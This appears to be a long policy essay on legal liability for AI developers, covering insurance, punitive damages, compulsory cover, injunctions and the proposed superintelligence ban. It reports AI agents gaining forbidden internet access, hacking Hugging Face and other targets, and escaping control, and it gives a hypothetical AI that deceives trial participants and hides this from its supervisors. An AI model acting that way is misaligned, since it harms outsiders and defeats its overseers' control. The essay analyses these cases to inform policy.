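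### Was an executive ever at risk?

Some of the chatbot changes followed civil suits that named individuals. Garcia sued Character.AI and its two founders, and Raine's parents sued OpenAI and Altman. Both suits also threatened the companies with damages and bad publicity, so it is impossible to tell from the timing whether personal liability made any difference. Altman might have been alarmed by the claim against him, or he might have left it to the lawyers and expected OpenAI to pay.

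Musk was not a defendant in the Tesla case, though the jury heard what he had said about Autopilot. No public threat to an Anthropic executive preceded the company's decisions in July or October. In the Cruise case, prosecutors acted against the company and charged no executive. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned less than four weeks after California suspended the company's permits, and Cruise dismissed nine other executives in December 2023. The regulator's action against the company thus harmed its executives personally.

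Only ChatGPT for Teens came after both a criminal investigation of OpenAI and Florida's attempt to hold Altman personally liable. Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) mentioned legal action over young users in covering the launch. But OpenAI had already said in *Building towards age prediction* (2025), seven months before the criminal investigation, that ChatGPT should respond differently to a 15-year-old than to an adult. Florida may have sped up a plan that OpenAI already had.

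## What if the harm is insured, or too large to pay for?

Sam Altman could reasonably expect OpenAI to cover a judgment against him, and OpenAI could hope that an insurer would cover part of one against the company. Both would then have less to fear from a lawsuit. The damages from a large enough disaster could also exceed everything the company and its insurers own.

### How insurance changes incentives

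Suppose a company has a 2% chance each year of causing $500 million of harm that it would have to pay for, and $4 million of testing would halve that chance. Without insurance, testing saves the company $5 million a year on average, so it tests. If it buys full cover for a fixed premium of $10 million, testing saves it nothing, so it stops. Economists call this moral hazard.

The insurer can restore the incentive to test if it can tell whether the company does. It could charge $5 million to a company that tests and $10 million to one that doesn't. It could also make the company pay the first part of any loss, or refuse to insure anyone without certain safeguards.

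Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines when insurers reduce harm overall. He thinks they can help most with rare, very large accidents that hurt people other than customers, because customers can't punish the company by buying elsewhere and founders tend to be overconfident about disasters. One of his examples, published seven months before the Hugging Face break-in, is a model that escapes during testing and commits several major cybercrimes. Trout now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which insures AI agents, but *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026) notes that he finished the research before he joined.

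His best precedent is American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and adjusts each plant's premium according to the results. Cyber insurance is a less encouraging precedent. The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff found that cyber insurers competed on price, asked little of their customers and checked inconsistently. The insurers also reimbursed ransoms, which may have encouraged more attacks. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* nevertheless treats cyber insurance as a model, because insurers send applicants long questionnaires about their security and charge less for good safeguards. An AI insurer that relied only on questionnaires would probably repeat cyber insurers' failures, since its customers know far more about their models than it does.

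An insurer's incentives also depend on the type of liability. Under strict liability, an insurer saves money only when its customers cause less harm or escape detection. Under negligence, it can also save money if the industry's standards stay low, because courts often judge a company's care by what its competitors do. Trout warns that a single insurer covering a whole industry might then have little interest in safety research that would raise the standard for everyone.

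### Insurers back away from AI

Insurers have mostly tried to avoid covering AI. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording for American policies, introduced an optional exclusion for generative AI in January 2026. According to the law firm Fenwick, it applies to general liability policies, which businesses ordinarily carry in case they injure someone or damage property. More than 60 insurance groups have asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI (Allen, 2026, *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*). Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers were among them, and regulators approved more than 80% of the requests (PYMNTS, *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*).

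One of the broadest exclusions, from W.R. Berkley, removes cover for any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A defendant could therefore lose its cover just because the plaintiff mentions AI in the complaint. In July, the Insurance Services Office confirmed that it was drafting further exclusions for AI agents.

Insurers with permission to exclude AI from their policies don't necessarily do so. AIG, for example, obtained permission but said it had no plans to use it. For now, most of insurers' exposure to AI agents comes from older policies that don't mention AI, which insurers call silent cover. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes) reports an estimate that the share is more than 90%. A company with silent cover may not learn whether it is insured until a court decides.

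Insurers have two reasons to be wary of covering AI. First, losses from generative AI have ranged from 812 Canadian dollars, over bad advice from Air Canada's chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, so nobody knows what a typical claim costs. Second, three developers supply the models behind more than 80% of business uses, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). An insurer with a thousand customers normally expects only a few to have accidents in the same year, but one flaw in a popular model could hurt them all at once.

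Some insurers sell cover for AI. Armilla offers up to $25 million per customer and AIUC up to $50 million. AIUC also requires customers to meet its safety standard for AI agents, with outside evaluations every quarter. Cyber insurers neglected this kind of checking.

The leading developers need far more than $50 million. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though Semafor noted that sources disputed the figure. The reported $300 million is a little over two days of OpenAI's current revenue. According to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026), Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its copyright settlement, and the company warned investors that a catastrophe could exceed what insurers can cover.

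Developers have therefore considered insuring themselves, either by setting aside investors' money, as EconoFact describes, or through a captive, an insurance company that the developer owns. A captive spreads the cost of an accident over time but does not move it to anyone else unless it buys cover from other insurers. The developer still has a reason to be careful, but no outsider with money at stake checks its safeguards, and a captive is unlikely to tell its owner to delay a release.

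Developers also protect themselves through contracts with their customers. OpenAI's standard terms cap its liability to a business customer at the fees paid in the previous 12 months, with an exception for claims such as copyright infringement. If a start-up pays $50,000 a year for a model and its medication app kills a patient, the start-up could recover at most $50,000 from OpenAI. The patient's family never signed the contract, so they could still sue OpenAI for the full amount. But they may find it easier to sue the start-up, which would then have more reason than OpenAI to be careful, even though it is less able to fix the model.

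Allen argues that businesses will treat an AI use they cannot insure as almost forbidden, so insurers are unintentionally acting as harsh regulators. In one survey cited by Trout and colleagues, about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because they worried about errors. But the same report found that companies' spending on the most advanced AI grew by more than 300% in 2025, so any slowing effect has been weak. The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think the fears are exaggerated or unwarranted, and expect a separate market for AI insurance to develop, as one did for cyber insurance. Such a market seems likely for errors like chatbots giving bad refunds, since insurers will soon have plenty of claims to learn from, but much less likely for catastrophes, where getting that data would mean waiting for catastrophes to happen.

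### Who pays for a manager's mistakes?

The imaginary vice-president who approved a dangerous test has more protection than her company. If a victim sued her, the company would probably indemnify her, or pay on her behalf. Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, lets a company pay a manager's legal fees, damages and criminal fines if she acted in good faith. In a criminal case, she must also have had no reasonable cause to think her conduct unlawful. When shareholders sue her on the company's behalf, the company can generally pay only her legal costs, since otherwise it would be paying damages to itself.

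Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance fills much of that gap, and it also protects managers whose company has gone bankrupt. These policies usually exclude deliberate crime and fraud, but often only after a court makes a final finding. Until then the insurer pays for the manager's lawyers, and most civil cases settle before any finding. The policies also commonly exclude claims for bodily injury, so in the suits over ChatGPT users' deaths, Altman's protection is more likely to come from OpenAI than from a D&O insurer.

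Outside directors, also called independent directors, almost never pay anything themselves. *Outside Director Liability* (2006), by Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner, found 13 cases in the 25 years or so after 1980 in which outside directors of American public companies had paid damages or legal costs from their own pockets. In the two best-known cases, which followed accounting frauds, Enron's directors agreed to pay about $13 million and WorldCom's about $25 million. Both companies had gone bankrupt, the claims far exceeded the insurance, and the plaintiffs wanted to make an example of the directors.

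Executives pay out of their own pockets somewhat more often, especially when a regulator requires it. The Securities and Exchange Commission usually makes people who settle promise not to seek reimbursement of their penalties. The main American law against foreign bribery bars companies from paying their managers' fines. Legislators could copy that rule for AI, so that a fine would deter a manager roughly as much as its size suggests.

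Such a rule is unnecessary for prison, because a company cannot serve a manager's sentence. But it can pay for an excellent defence. When prosecutors pressed the accounting firm KPMG to stop paying the legal fees of employees accused of selling illegal tax shelters, a federal judge held that the prosecutors had violated the employees' rights. He dismissed the charges against 13 defendants, and an appeal court upheld the dismissal in 2008. The vice-president could therefore expect her company to pay for good lawyers at her trial, which makes prison less likely.

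AI may weaken managers' protection against civil claims. Some of the new exclusions apply to directors and officers insurance, and Sellers reports that Anthropic disclosed rising costs for this cover. A manager whose policy excludes AI would depend entirely on her company's promise to pay. A bankrupt company may be unable to keep that promise, so she would have more reason to worry about harms large enough to bankrupt it.

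### More harm than the company is worth

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), by the economist Steven Shavell, analyses what happens when a company cannot pay for all the harm it causes. A company is judgment-proof when a court could award more in damages than the company owns. It then ignores any harm beyond the value of its assets, because it cannot lose more than that.

Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company expects to lose only $1 billion, because it can't lose more than it is worth. A safeguard that halved the chance would prevent $5 billion of expected harm but save the company only $500 million. The company would therefore refuse to spend $2 billion on it, even though society would gain a net $3 billion. The company would also release the model for a profit of $3 billion, which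 it would not do if it had to pay for all the harm.

If the damages already exceed everything the company has, a higher award would change nothing. Replacing negligence with strict liability would also change nothing, unless the company had been careful enough to avoid liability under negligence.

However, the risk of bankruptcy makes safety slightly cheaper for a company. If a disaster bankrupts it, victims take whatever money it has left, so a dollar it spent on safety is one it would have lost anyway. With a 1% chance of such a disaster, a dollar of safety costs the company about 99 cents, a discount too small to matter for rare catastrophes.

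The tenfold gap probably understates the problem for an AI developer. A company's market value reflects what investors expect it to earn, so it would fall sharply after the company caused a trillion-dollar disaster. Trout notes that AI start-ups own mostly software, know-how and a brand, and that their staff can leave for competitors because California does not enforce non-compete agreements. If victims could recover only $20 billion from a company previously valued at $100 billion, they would get 2% of their losses. Shareholders would still lose the whole $100 billion, which gives them some reason for caution. But they would lose most of it in any disaster that destroyed the business, so they would have no extra reason to prevent the worst ones.

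In 2025, Trout considered whether developers could pay $20 billion, roughly the most he thinks commercial insurers could cover for one company. He thought Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, smaller start-ups clearly could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic might if investors stayed calm. OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues have grown enormously since then, so they could probably raise the money more easily now. A trillion dollars is still far more than any of these companies could pay, except perhaps the largest technology companies.

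Companies in other industries appear to respond to this limit. Trout cites Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of Texas oil and gas producers, who could once pollute and then avoid paying for the damage by going bankrupt. After the state made them buy insurance or post a bond, some smaller producers with poor environmental records left the industry, and environmental damage fell. Oil wells are a favourable case for insurance, though, because an insurer can look up how often a well leaks.

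This limit is one reason van der Merwe and colleagues prefer regulation to tort law. A regulator can order the $2 billion safeguard whether or not the company could pay for the disaster.

### Suing over the near miss

Gabriel Weil thinks courts could still do much to constrain AI companies. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024), he proposes that when a company causes a smaller harm that it can afford to pay for, courts should charge it for the catastrophe that might have happened. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial has trouble finding volunteers, so it deceives or pressures people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants become ill and suffer $100,000 of harm each.

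Ordinary damages would be $10 million. But suppose a jury also finds that using this system carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected cost of that risk is:

*0.2% × $1 trillion = $2 billion*

Weil would award this amount as punitive damages, $20 million for each participant. A developer that expected such awards would have to take the risk of catastrophe seriously beforehand, while it could still pay damages.

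A $2 billion award makes the company pay the full cost of the risk only if a successful lawsuit was certain to follow. If there was just a 10% chance that the system would cause a smaller harm and lead to a successful suit, the company would expect to pay only $200 million. The jury would have to award $20 billion to correct for this, and an award that large could bankrupt many developers. The proposal therefore works best when a dangerous system is likely to cause smaller accidents first.

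American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, and most AI accidents will involve neither. Weil wants courts or legislatures to drop that requirement when the damages are meant to account for uninsurable risk. OpenAI's case comes closer than most to meeting the requirement, because one of its teams had seen an agent get forbidden internet access about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

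The Constitution's due process guarantee also limits punitive damages. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable, and Weil's award is 200 times the compensation. He can point to a 1993 case in which the Court upheld punitive damages 526 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. But that scheme was a deliberate fraud with a fairly definite target. A judge would find it much harder to apply the precedent to a hypothetical catastrophe with millions of victims who are not in court.

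The size of the award then depends on someone's estimate of the risk. If one expert put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2% and another at 0.02%, the award would be $2 billion or $200 million, and AI researchers disagree by more than a factor of ten. Weil replies that every policy on AI risk relies on such an estimate, and that a jury at least knows how one system failed, while a regulator has to guess in advance. He is right that regulators can't avoid estimating the risk, but they can require a test or a monitoring system without agreeing on an exact probability. They also don't have to choose a number soon after hearing from a hundred sick people, as a jury would.

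The most serious weakness, as Weil himself points out, is that there may be no smaller accident to sue over. A model might behave well until it causes a catastrophe, or companies might prevent small accidents without making large ones less likely. Victims of a near miss may also decide not to sue, as Hugging Face did. The prospect of $2 billion would probably have changed its mind, but it would also have given OpenAI a strong reason not to come forward.

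### Compulsory cover and the nuclear model

Weil would also make developers carry more insurance as their models become more dangerous. A developer could not deploy a model unless an insurer agreed to cover it or investors put up the money instead. This requirement would affect the pace of AI more directly than any damages award, because the company would face the cost before release. It would also let insurers block a release, even a worthwhile one.

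Trout agrees that insurance should be compulsory but thinks a badly designed rule would achieve little. If every business using AI had to carry $100 million of cover, insurers would exclude catastrophes and the largest developers would use captives, which are insurers they own themselves. He would require only the few most advanced developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover each, for catastrophes only, and he would ban captives.

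Insurers told Trout that a few hundred million dollars of such cover might cost 6% to 10% of the amount insured each year. He expects them to refuse to insure much more than $500 million. If they did sell $2 billion of cover at 10%, the premium would be $200 million a year. OpenAI earns that in a day and a half, but a start-up with $100 million of revenue could not pay it. Trout suggests that developers instead form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Each developer would then have a reason to check the others' safety, though competitors sharing an insurer might also agree to go easy on one another.

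The closest precedent is the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 because insurers would not fully cover nuclear power stations. It has three parts:

- The operator of a large reactor must buy the maximum private insurance available, now $500 million for each site.
- If an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes up to about $158 million for each of its reactors, at no more than about $25 million a year. With roughly 95 reactors, that adds about $15 billion.
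- The operators' liability ends there. Congress has promised to consider further compensation but has not set aside money for it.

The nuclear industry has never had to use the shared layer. The 1979 Three Mile Island accident cost insurers about $71 million. But the cap could be far too low, since the Japanese government has put the cost of the Fukushima disaster at more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion.

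Allen describes a version for AI with about $500 million of private insurance for each developer and a shared pool in the low tens of billions. Because there are so few leading developers, each would have much more at stake in the others' conduct than a reactor operator does. Five developers sharing a $20 billion pool equally would owe $4 billion each. Under such a scheme, OpenAI's rivals would have had a direct financial interest in how it contained its agents.

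Even so, $20 billion is only 2% of a trillion-dollar disaster. Weil opposes the nuclear model because the cap leaves the rest of the risk with the public. He thinks this is tolerable for reactors, which regulators know how to make safe, but not for AI, which nobody knows how to make safe at every level of capability. Another difference, according to Allen, is that a reactor accident happens in one place, while a flaw in a model could cause losses at thousands of businesses, and lawyers could spend years arguing over whether the losses counted as one event.

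Weil objects to the cap, and legislators could adopt the shared pool without it. Developers would pay into the pool and remain liable for everything beyond it. Victims would be more certain of some compensation, and a rich developer would still risk losing its remaining assets. The nuclear industry wanted the cap as a condition of building reactors, but AI companies are already building AI systems without one.

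### Would prison deter what damages cannot?

An executive can go to prison whether or not her company can pay for the harm. Even if she owns far too little to compensate the victims of a trillion-dollar disaster, she can still lose years of her freedom.

But prison sentences have a maximum too. Suppose the executive from the earlier example, who receives 1% of the profit and would give up $500 million to avoid prison, runs the $100 billion company. The $2 billion safeguard costs her $20 million. It lowers the chance of disaster by half a percentage point, so even if a disaster were certain to send her to prison, the safeguard would be worth only $2.5 million to her, and she would refuse it, as the company does.

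A head of safety who received 0.01% of the profit would lose only $200,000 by approving the safeguard, and she would approve it if her chance of conviction after a disaster was at least 8%. But at many AI companies, a founder with a much larger share makes the final decision.

These figures also hold only if a court could still try her. After a disaster that killed millions of people or brought down the government, there might be no working court, and she might be dead. An executive who thought about this would want to stay alive, like everyone else, but the threat of prison or damages would add little to that incentive.

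Prosecutors could instead act on near misses, as Weil wants civil juries to do. Many American states make it a crime to recklessly put another person in danger of death or serious injury, even if nobody gets hurt. The prosecution would have to prove that the executive knew of a substantial risk, but the jury would not have to put a dollar value on that risk, and the company's ability to pay would not matter. July's break-in mostly endangered data, so this offence would not have covered it.

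## Would liability slow AI research or only its release?

Damages depend on how many people a product hurts, so most of an AI company's liability usually arises after release. A flaw that seriously harms one user in a million would probably harm nobody while 5,000 employees use the model, but about 500 people once 500 million customers do. Some legal claims also require a sale. Product liability generally applies to things a company has put on the market, and consumer-protection suits require customers the company has misled. Consistent with this pattern, lawsuits reduced medical device makers' product launches but not their patenting.

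AI fits it less well, because a company can use a model extensively, and harm strangers with it, before any customer sees it.

### From training to release

The table shows the position in the United States today.

| Stage | Who could be harmed | Who could sue | Who could be prosecuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Authors and publishers whose work the company copies | Copyright owners | Anyone who wilfully infringes copyright for profit |
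| Internal testing | Outsiders whose computers or data an agent reaches | Those outsiders, and state governments | Hardly anyone, unless a person meant the agent to break in |
| Internal use | The same outsiders, and employees | The same outsiders; employees usually get workers' compensation instead | Anyone who deliberately uses the model to commit a crime |
| Public release | Users, and people whom users or agents harm | Users, families, businesses and state governments | Mostly users; the company if someone there meant to help them |

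Copyright is the main source of claims at the training stage, and these claims don't depend on release, because the company copies the works before the model exists. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement did not end them. The publisher of the "Chicken Soup for the Soul" books, which had opted out of the settlement, sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and several other companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *‘Chicken Soup’ Publisher Adds to Copyright Suits of AI Giants* (2026). In *Shakespeare v Anthropic* (2026), filed in June, a large group of writers sued Anthropic along with its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and one of its founders, Benjamin Mann.

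Copyright suits mainly change where companies get their data. A federal judge held in 2025 that Anthropic could train on books it had bought but could not keep a library of pirated ones. The company could therefore reduce its legal risk by paying for books, which makes training more expensive but does not stop it.

When an AI system causes harm during testing, the victims are strangers to the company. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) also alleges that AI agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and got around a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. The victims may have good legal claims, but most of them lost little. A state that lost a data fee and a police department that wasted a few hours could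 not win enough to change a company's research plans.

Models that a company keeps for its own use create a bigger gap. AI now does a good deal of AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) cites an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research.

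In the earlier example, a model cost $350 million to train and would earn $400 million if released. If the company could gain more than $350 million by using the model in its own research, it would train the model even if liability made release impossible. Customers would lose a product, but research would continue and outsiders would know less about it.

Few companies could fund research for long without releasing products. OpenAI spends more than it earns, and its investors presumably expect it to sell what it builds. Very heavy liability at release would therefore eventually reduce research spending, but a company with patient investors could continue its research for years.

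### Asking a judge to stop the work

A court order can stop research directly. Florida's original suit against OpenAI was mostly about ChatGPT as a product. It included claims of deception, negligence and product liability, according to the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices*. EPIC, a privacy group, notes that the state also wanted the court to declare the sale of ChatGPT a public nuisance. In September the state went further and asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. That request was still pending in mid-November, according to a Reuters report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

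OpenAI told Reuters that it had paused training its most capable models after Florida's filing and would not resume until it had more safeguards. But it had already put its largest planned training run on hold by the end of August, before Florida asked for the order, so the filing may have prolonged a pause that began for other reasons. If the filing did cause the pause, this is the clearest case so far of a civil suit slowing AI research, and it did so before any judge had ruled.

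On 12 November 2026, the nonprofits Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI filed a broader suit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A private plaintiff cannot win damages under this law, only court orders and the return of money the defendant wrongly took. The "unlawful" part works by borrowing, so a business that breaks some other law also breaks this one. The nonprofits call five practices unlawful:

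- letting AI systems improve themselves repeatedly;
- developing AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence;
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers;
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

No California statute prohibits companies from building human-level AI, so the plaintiffs also need the law of public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers a community's health or interferes with its use of property. AI agents have already hacked computers and escaped control, so claims about such conduct look like ordinary nuisance. The first three claims depend much more on predictions. A judge can stop a nuisance before it happens, but normally wants evidence that harm is likely, not merely possible.

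The plaintiffs' best evidence of future harm comes from the defendants. The plaintiffs quote Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", and Sam Altman's remark in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world". These statements make it awkward for either company to call the danger imaginary. But they are guesses about AI in general, and little evidence of what Meta's next model would do. If the suit succeeded because of them, other executives would also learn not to voice such worries.

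The plaintiffs must also show that they lost money or property, a requirement that California's voters added in 2004. They say the threat from AI forced them to divert resources from other work. That may be enough, because California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023 from a medical association that had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy.

Judges in California can refuse unfair-competition claims that would require them to make complicated economic policy. Freezing five of the world's most valuable technology projects would surely require that. The judge would have to decide which models count as new, how capable is too capable, and when the danger has passed. The lawyers in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* were doubtful about suing before a disaster happens.

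A complete freeze therefore looks unlikely. A narrower order is more plausible, such as a ban on testing hacking agents with live internet access, which Anthropic has already imposed on itself. California's attorney general has a better chance of winning one because he does not need to show that the state lost money, and his suit concerns a break-in that OpenAI admits.

An order of either kind would also put individuals at risk, because a judge can fine or jail people who knowingly disobey an injunction. A civil suit against a company could therefore lead to jail for its executives. Unlike the prosecutions discussed earlier, this risk does not depend on an accident, and the executives would know in advance exactly what they must not do.

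Civil law can also discourage companies from slowing down. AI users in Florida and California have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google for allegedly agreeing to "pace the frontier", or slow down together, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. Agreements between rivals to produce less are suspect under antitrust law, and successful plaintiffs can collect three times their losses. In principle such agreements can also be crimes, though prosecutors mostly reserve charges for schemes like price-fixing. A company can avoid this risk by slowing down alone, but it may lose customers. Slowing down because a statute or a court requires it is much safer legally, so even cautious companies have a reason to want a law.

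### A ban with prison sentences

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and unveiled the bill on 23 September. It would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI and pause the development of other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing an advanced model and get approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

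The bill defines superintelligence more broadly than usual. According to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, the definition includes systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, systems that someone could easily modify to do so, and any system capable of disempowering humanity.

According to Reason, the bill forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a prohibited system, even inside a company, and its criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Engineers and investors could therefore be guilty along with the chief executive. A person who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company would face "the corporate death penalty", which usually means forcing it to dissolve.

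The ban would also apply to a system with any one of six "precursor" traits, including the ability to automate AI research, to hack into computers or to deceive people. The imaginary vice-president who approved a test of a model's hacking skills would be in serious trouble under this bill whether or not the agents escaped, because her model would have a prohibited trait.

The threat of prison is much stronger when prosecutors don't have to wait for an accident. In the earlier example, the executive would receive 1% of a $400 million profit and would give up $500 million to avoid prison. When she could be prosecuted only after a disaster that had a 1% chance of happening, she abandoned the release only if her chance of conviction afterwards was above 76%. If the release itself were the crime, she would abandon it at any chance of conviction above 0.8%. Prosecutors would also find it easier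 to prove that a company had trained a huge model than to prove what one manager knew about a defect.

The same feature makes the bill's wording very important. Reason points out that the sponsors' press release describes today's models as able to "automate research to build smarter AI". If that is right, the ban would cover products that companies already sell, and might apply to everyone who possesses a copy. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. The bill's text seems to allow less than he suggested. A law that made most of the industry guilty would let prosecutors choose whom to charge.

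The sponsors reply that they are holding companies to their own promises. Bernie Sanders's Senate office wrote in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that Meta and OpenAI had each said they would stop development if a system became too dangerous to operate safely, and that Anthropic had promised something similar. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, and a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself had both endorsed the bill.

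Like the liability bills, the bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first. Democrats will control the next Congress, but President Trump opposes such restrictions and could veto a new version. Casar now wants a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI. How well the ban worked would depend on how the bill defined that term, which the September bill mentions once without defining. A ban on any use of AI in AI research would cover programmers who use a coding assistant, while companies could easily avoid a ban on research with no human involvement by having an employee approve each step.

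Sanders has also tried to limit the equipment that research needs. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which he introduced in the U.S. Senate in March, would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public. Inspectors can check for new buildings more easily than they can measure a model's abilities. But the moratorium would not stop a company from training a dangerous model in an existing data centre, and it would also delay other software, such as a hospital's scheduling system.

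### Laws that would protect developers

Opponents of these measures think the law should make it easier to build AI. Daniel Castro, president of the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake," citing medical research and lower costs for families (ITIF, 2026). At the September hearing on rogue agents, most of the Republican senators stressed competition with China. Joni Ernst of Iowa said, "What we don't want to do is fall behind China," according to Roll Call.

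Some proposals would reduce what injured people can win. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, covers AI that professionals such as doctors and lawyers use to serve clients. If the AI made an error, the client could sue the professional but usually not the developer. To earn this protection, the developer would have to publish information about how the model works, how it should behave and where it fails. It would lose the protection if it had acted recklessly or fraudulently.

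The argument for the RISE Act is that a doctor knows the patient and can check the AI's advice. Better information would help her do so. But she cannot retrain the model, and a developer that owes her patients nothing has less reason to. Most doctors in the American Medical Association's survey wanted protection for themselves, which is roughly the opposite of the Act's approach. The Act would also not affect most of today's suits, since neither Megan Garcia's son nor Adam Raine was a professional's client.

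A 2026 Illinois proposal, Senate Bill 3444, would have protected developers of the most advanced models from liability for disasters that caused harms such as 100 deaths or $1 billion of property damage, if the developers had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it.

A company's limited assets already protect it from most of a trillion-dollar claim, which the bill's supporters could say no company can plan for. The bill would have made the most difference for disasters costing between one billion dollars and a few tens of billions. The leading developers could probably pay for those, so the prospect of damages still gives them a strong reason to be careful.

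Other proposals would override, or pre-empt, state law. Companies complain that they cannot follow 50 different sets of rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (Congress Docket, 2025), a House bill introduced that September, would temporarily block certain state laws that restrict AI. Its last recorded action was a referral to committees in December.

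Blocking state AI laws would not necessarily block lawsuits. Negligence law applies to everybody, and Congress could override a state's rules on AI testing while leaving negligence law in place. Lawsuits would still become harder to win, because breaking a safety rule is strong evidence of negligence and a plaintiff would have fewer rules to point to. The SANDBOX Act, Senator Ted Cruz's 2025 proposal to let companies apply for temporary exemptions from federal rules, would also make lawsuits harder to win without necessarily blocking them, because an exempt company would have a better defence. Public Citizen condemned the bill as favouring "corporate immunity", which overstates what an exemption does.

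The law on medical devices is a fairer model than a moratorium on state rules alone, which would protect AI developers without requiring them to pass a federal test. Device makers escape most state-law claims only over devices that have passed the strictest federal review. An AI developer that passed a demanding federal test could reasonably ask for some protection in return.

LaCasse (2026) reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that California will designate independent organisations by 2028 to assess the risks of new frontier models. An early version of the law would have given developers a defence in injury suits if they passed the assessment. OpenAI has lobbied Congress for mandatory national safety rules. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote that the company supported global standards "even if that means slowing the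 advancement of model capabilities". National rules would reduce the uncertainty that companies complain about, and victims could keep their right to sue.

### Who would gain ground?

Small companies say that liability hurts them most, which is true of costs that don't depend on size. Spending $2 million to defend a suit successfully would cost a start-up worth $20 million a tenth of its value, while OpenAI takes in $2 million in about 21 minutes.

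Damages can have the opposite effect, because a small company can lose only what it has. Suppose a product has a 1% chance of causing $500 million of harm, and a $1 million safeguard would halve that chance. A large company that expected to pay for all the harm would install the safeguard, because it would cut expected damages by $2.5 million. A start-up with $20 million in assets would skip it, because it would save at most $100,000. Liability then gives the start-up an advantage in products where a large company would be more careful. Protecting start-ups from damages would increase that advantage, so legislators who want to help small companies could instead make weak suits quicker and cheaper to dismiss.

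A ban or licensing system would probably favour the leading companies over newcomers. A company with approval could keep selling while a new competitor waited for permission even to start development. The September bill might not favour the leaders at first, because their own models could be illegal.

Developers that publish their models' weights have more to fear from liability than those that keep them private. They often earn nothing from a download, and they cannot stop someone from removing the safeguards. A court would probably put most of the blame on a person who did that to commit a crime, but the developer might still have to argue about whether it should have expected this. Congress could protect developers from claims over versions that others had altered, while leaving them responsible for the version they published. That would keep open models available to start-ups and still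 give developers a reason to test a model before release, since they can't recall it afterward. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would be far harsher, because anyone who had downloaded a prohibited model would possess it.

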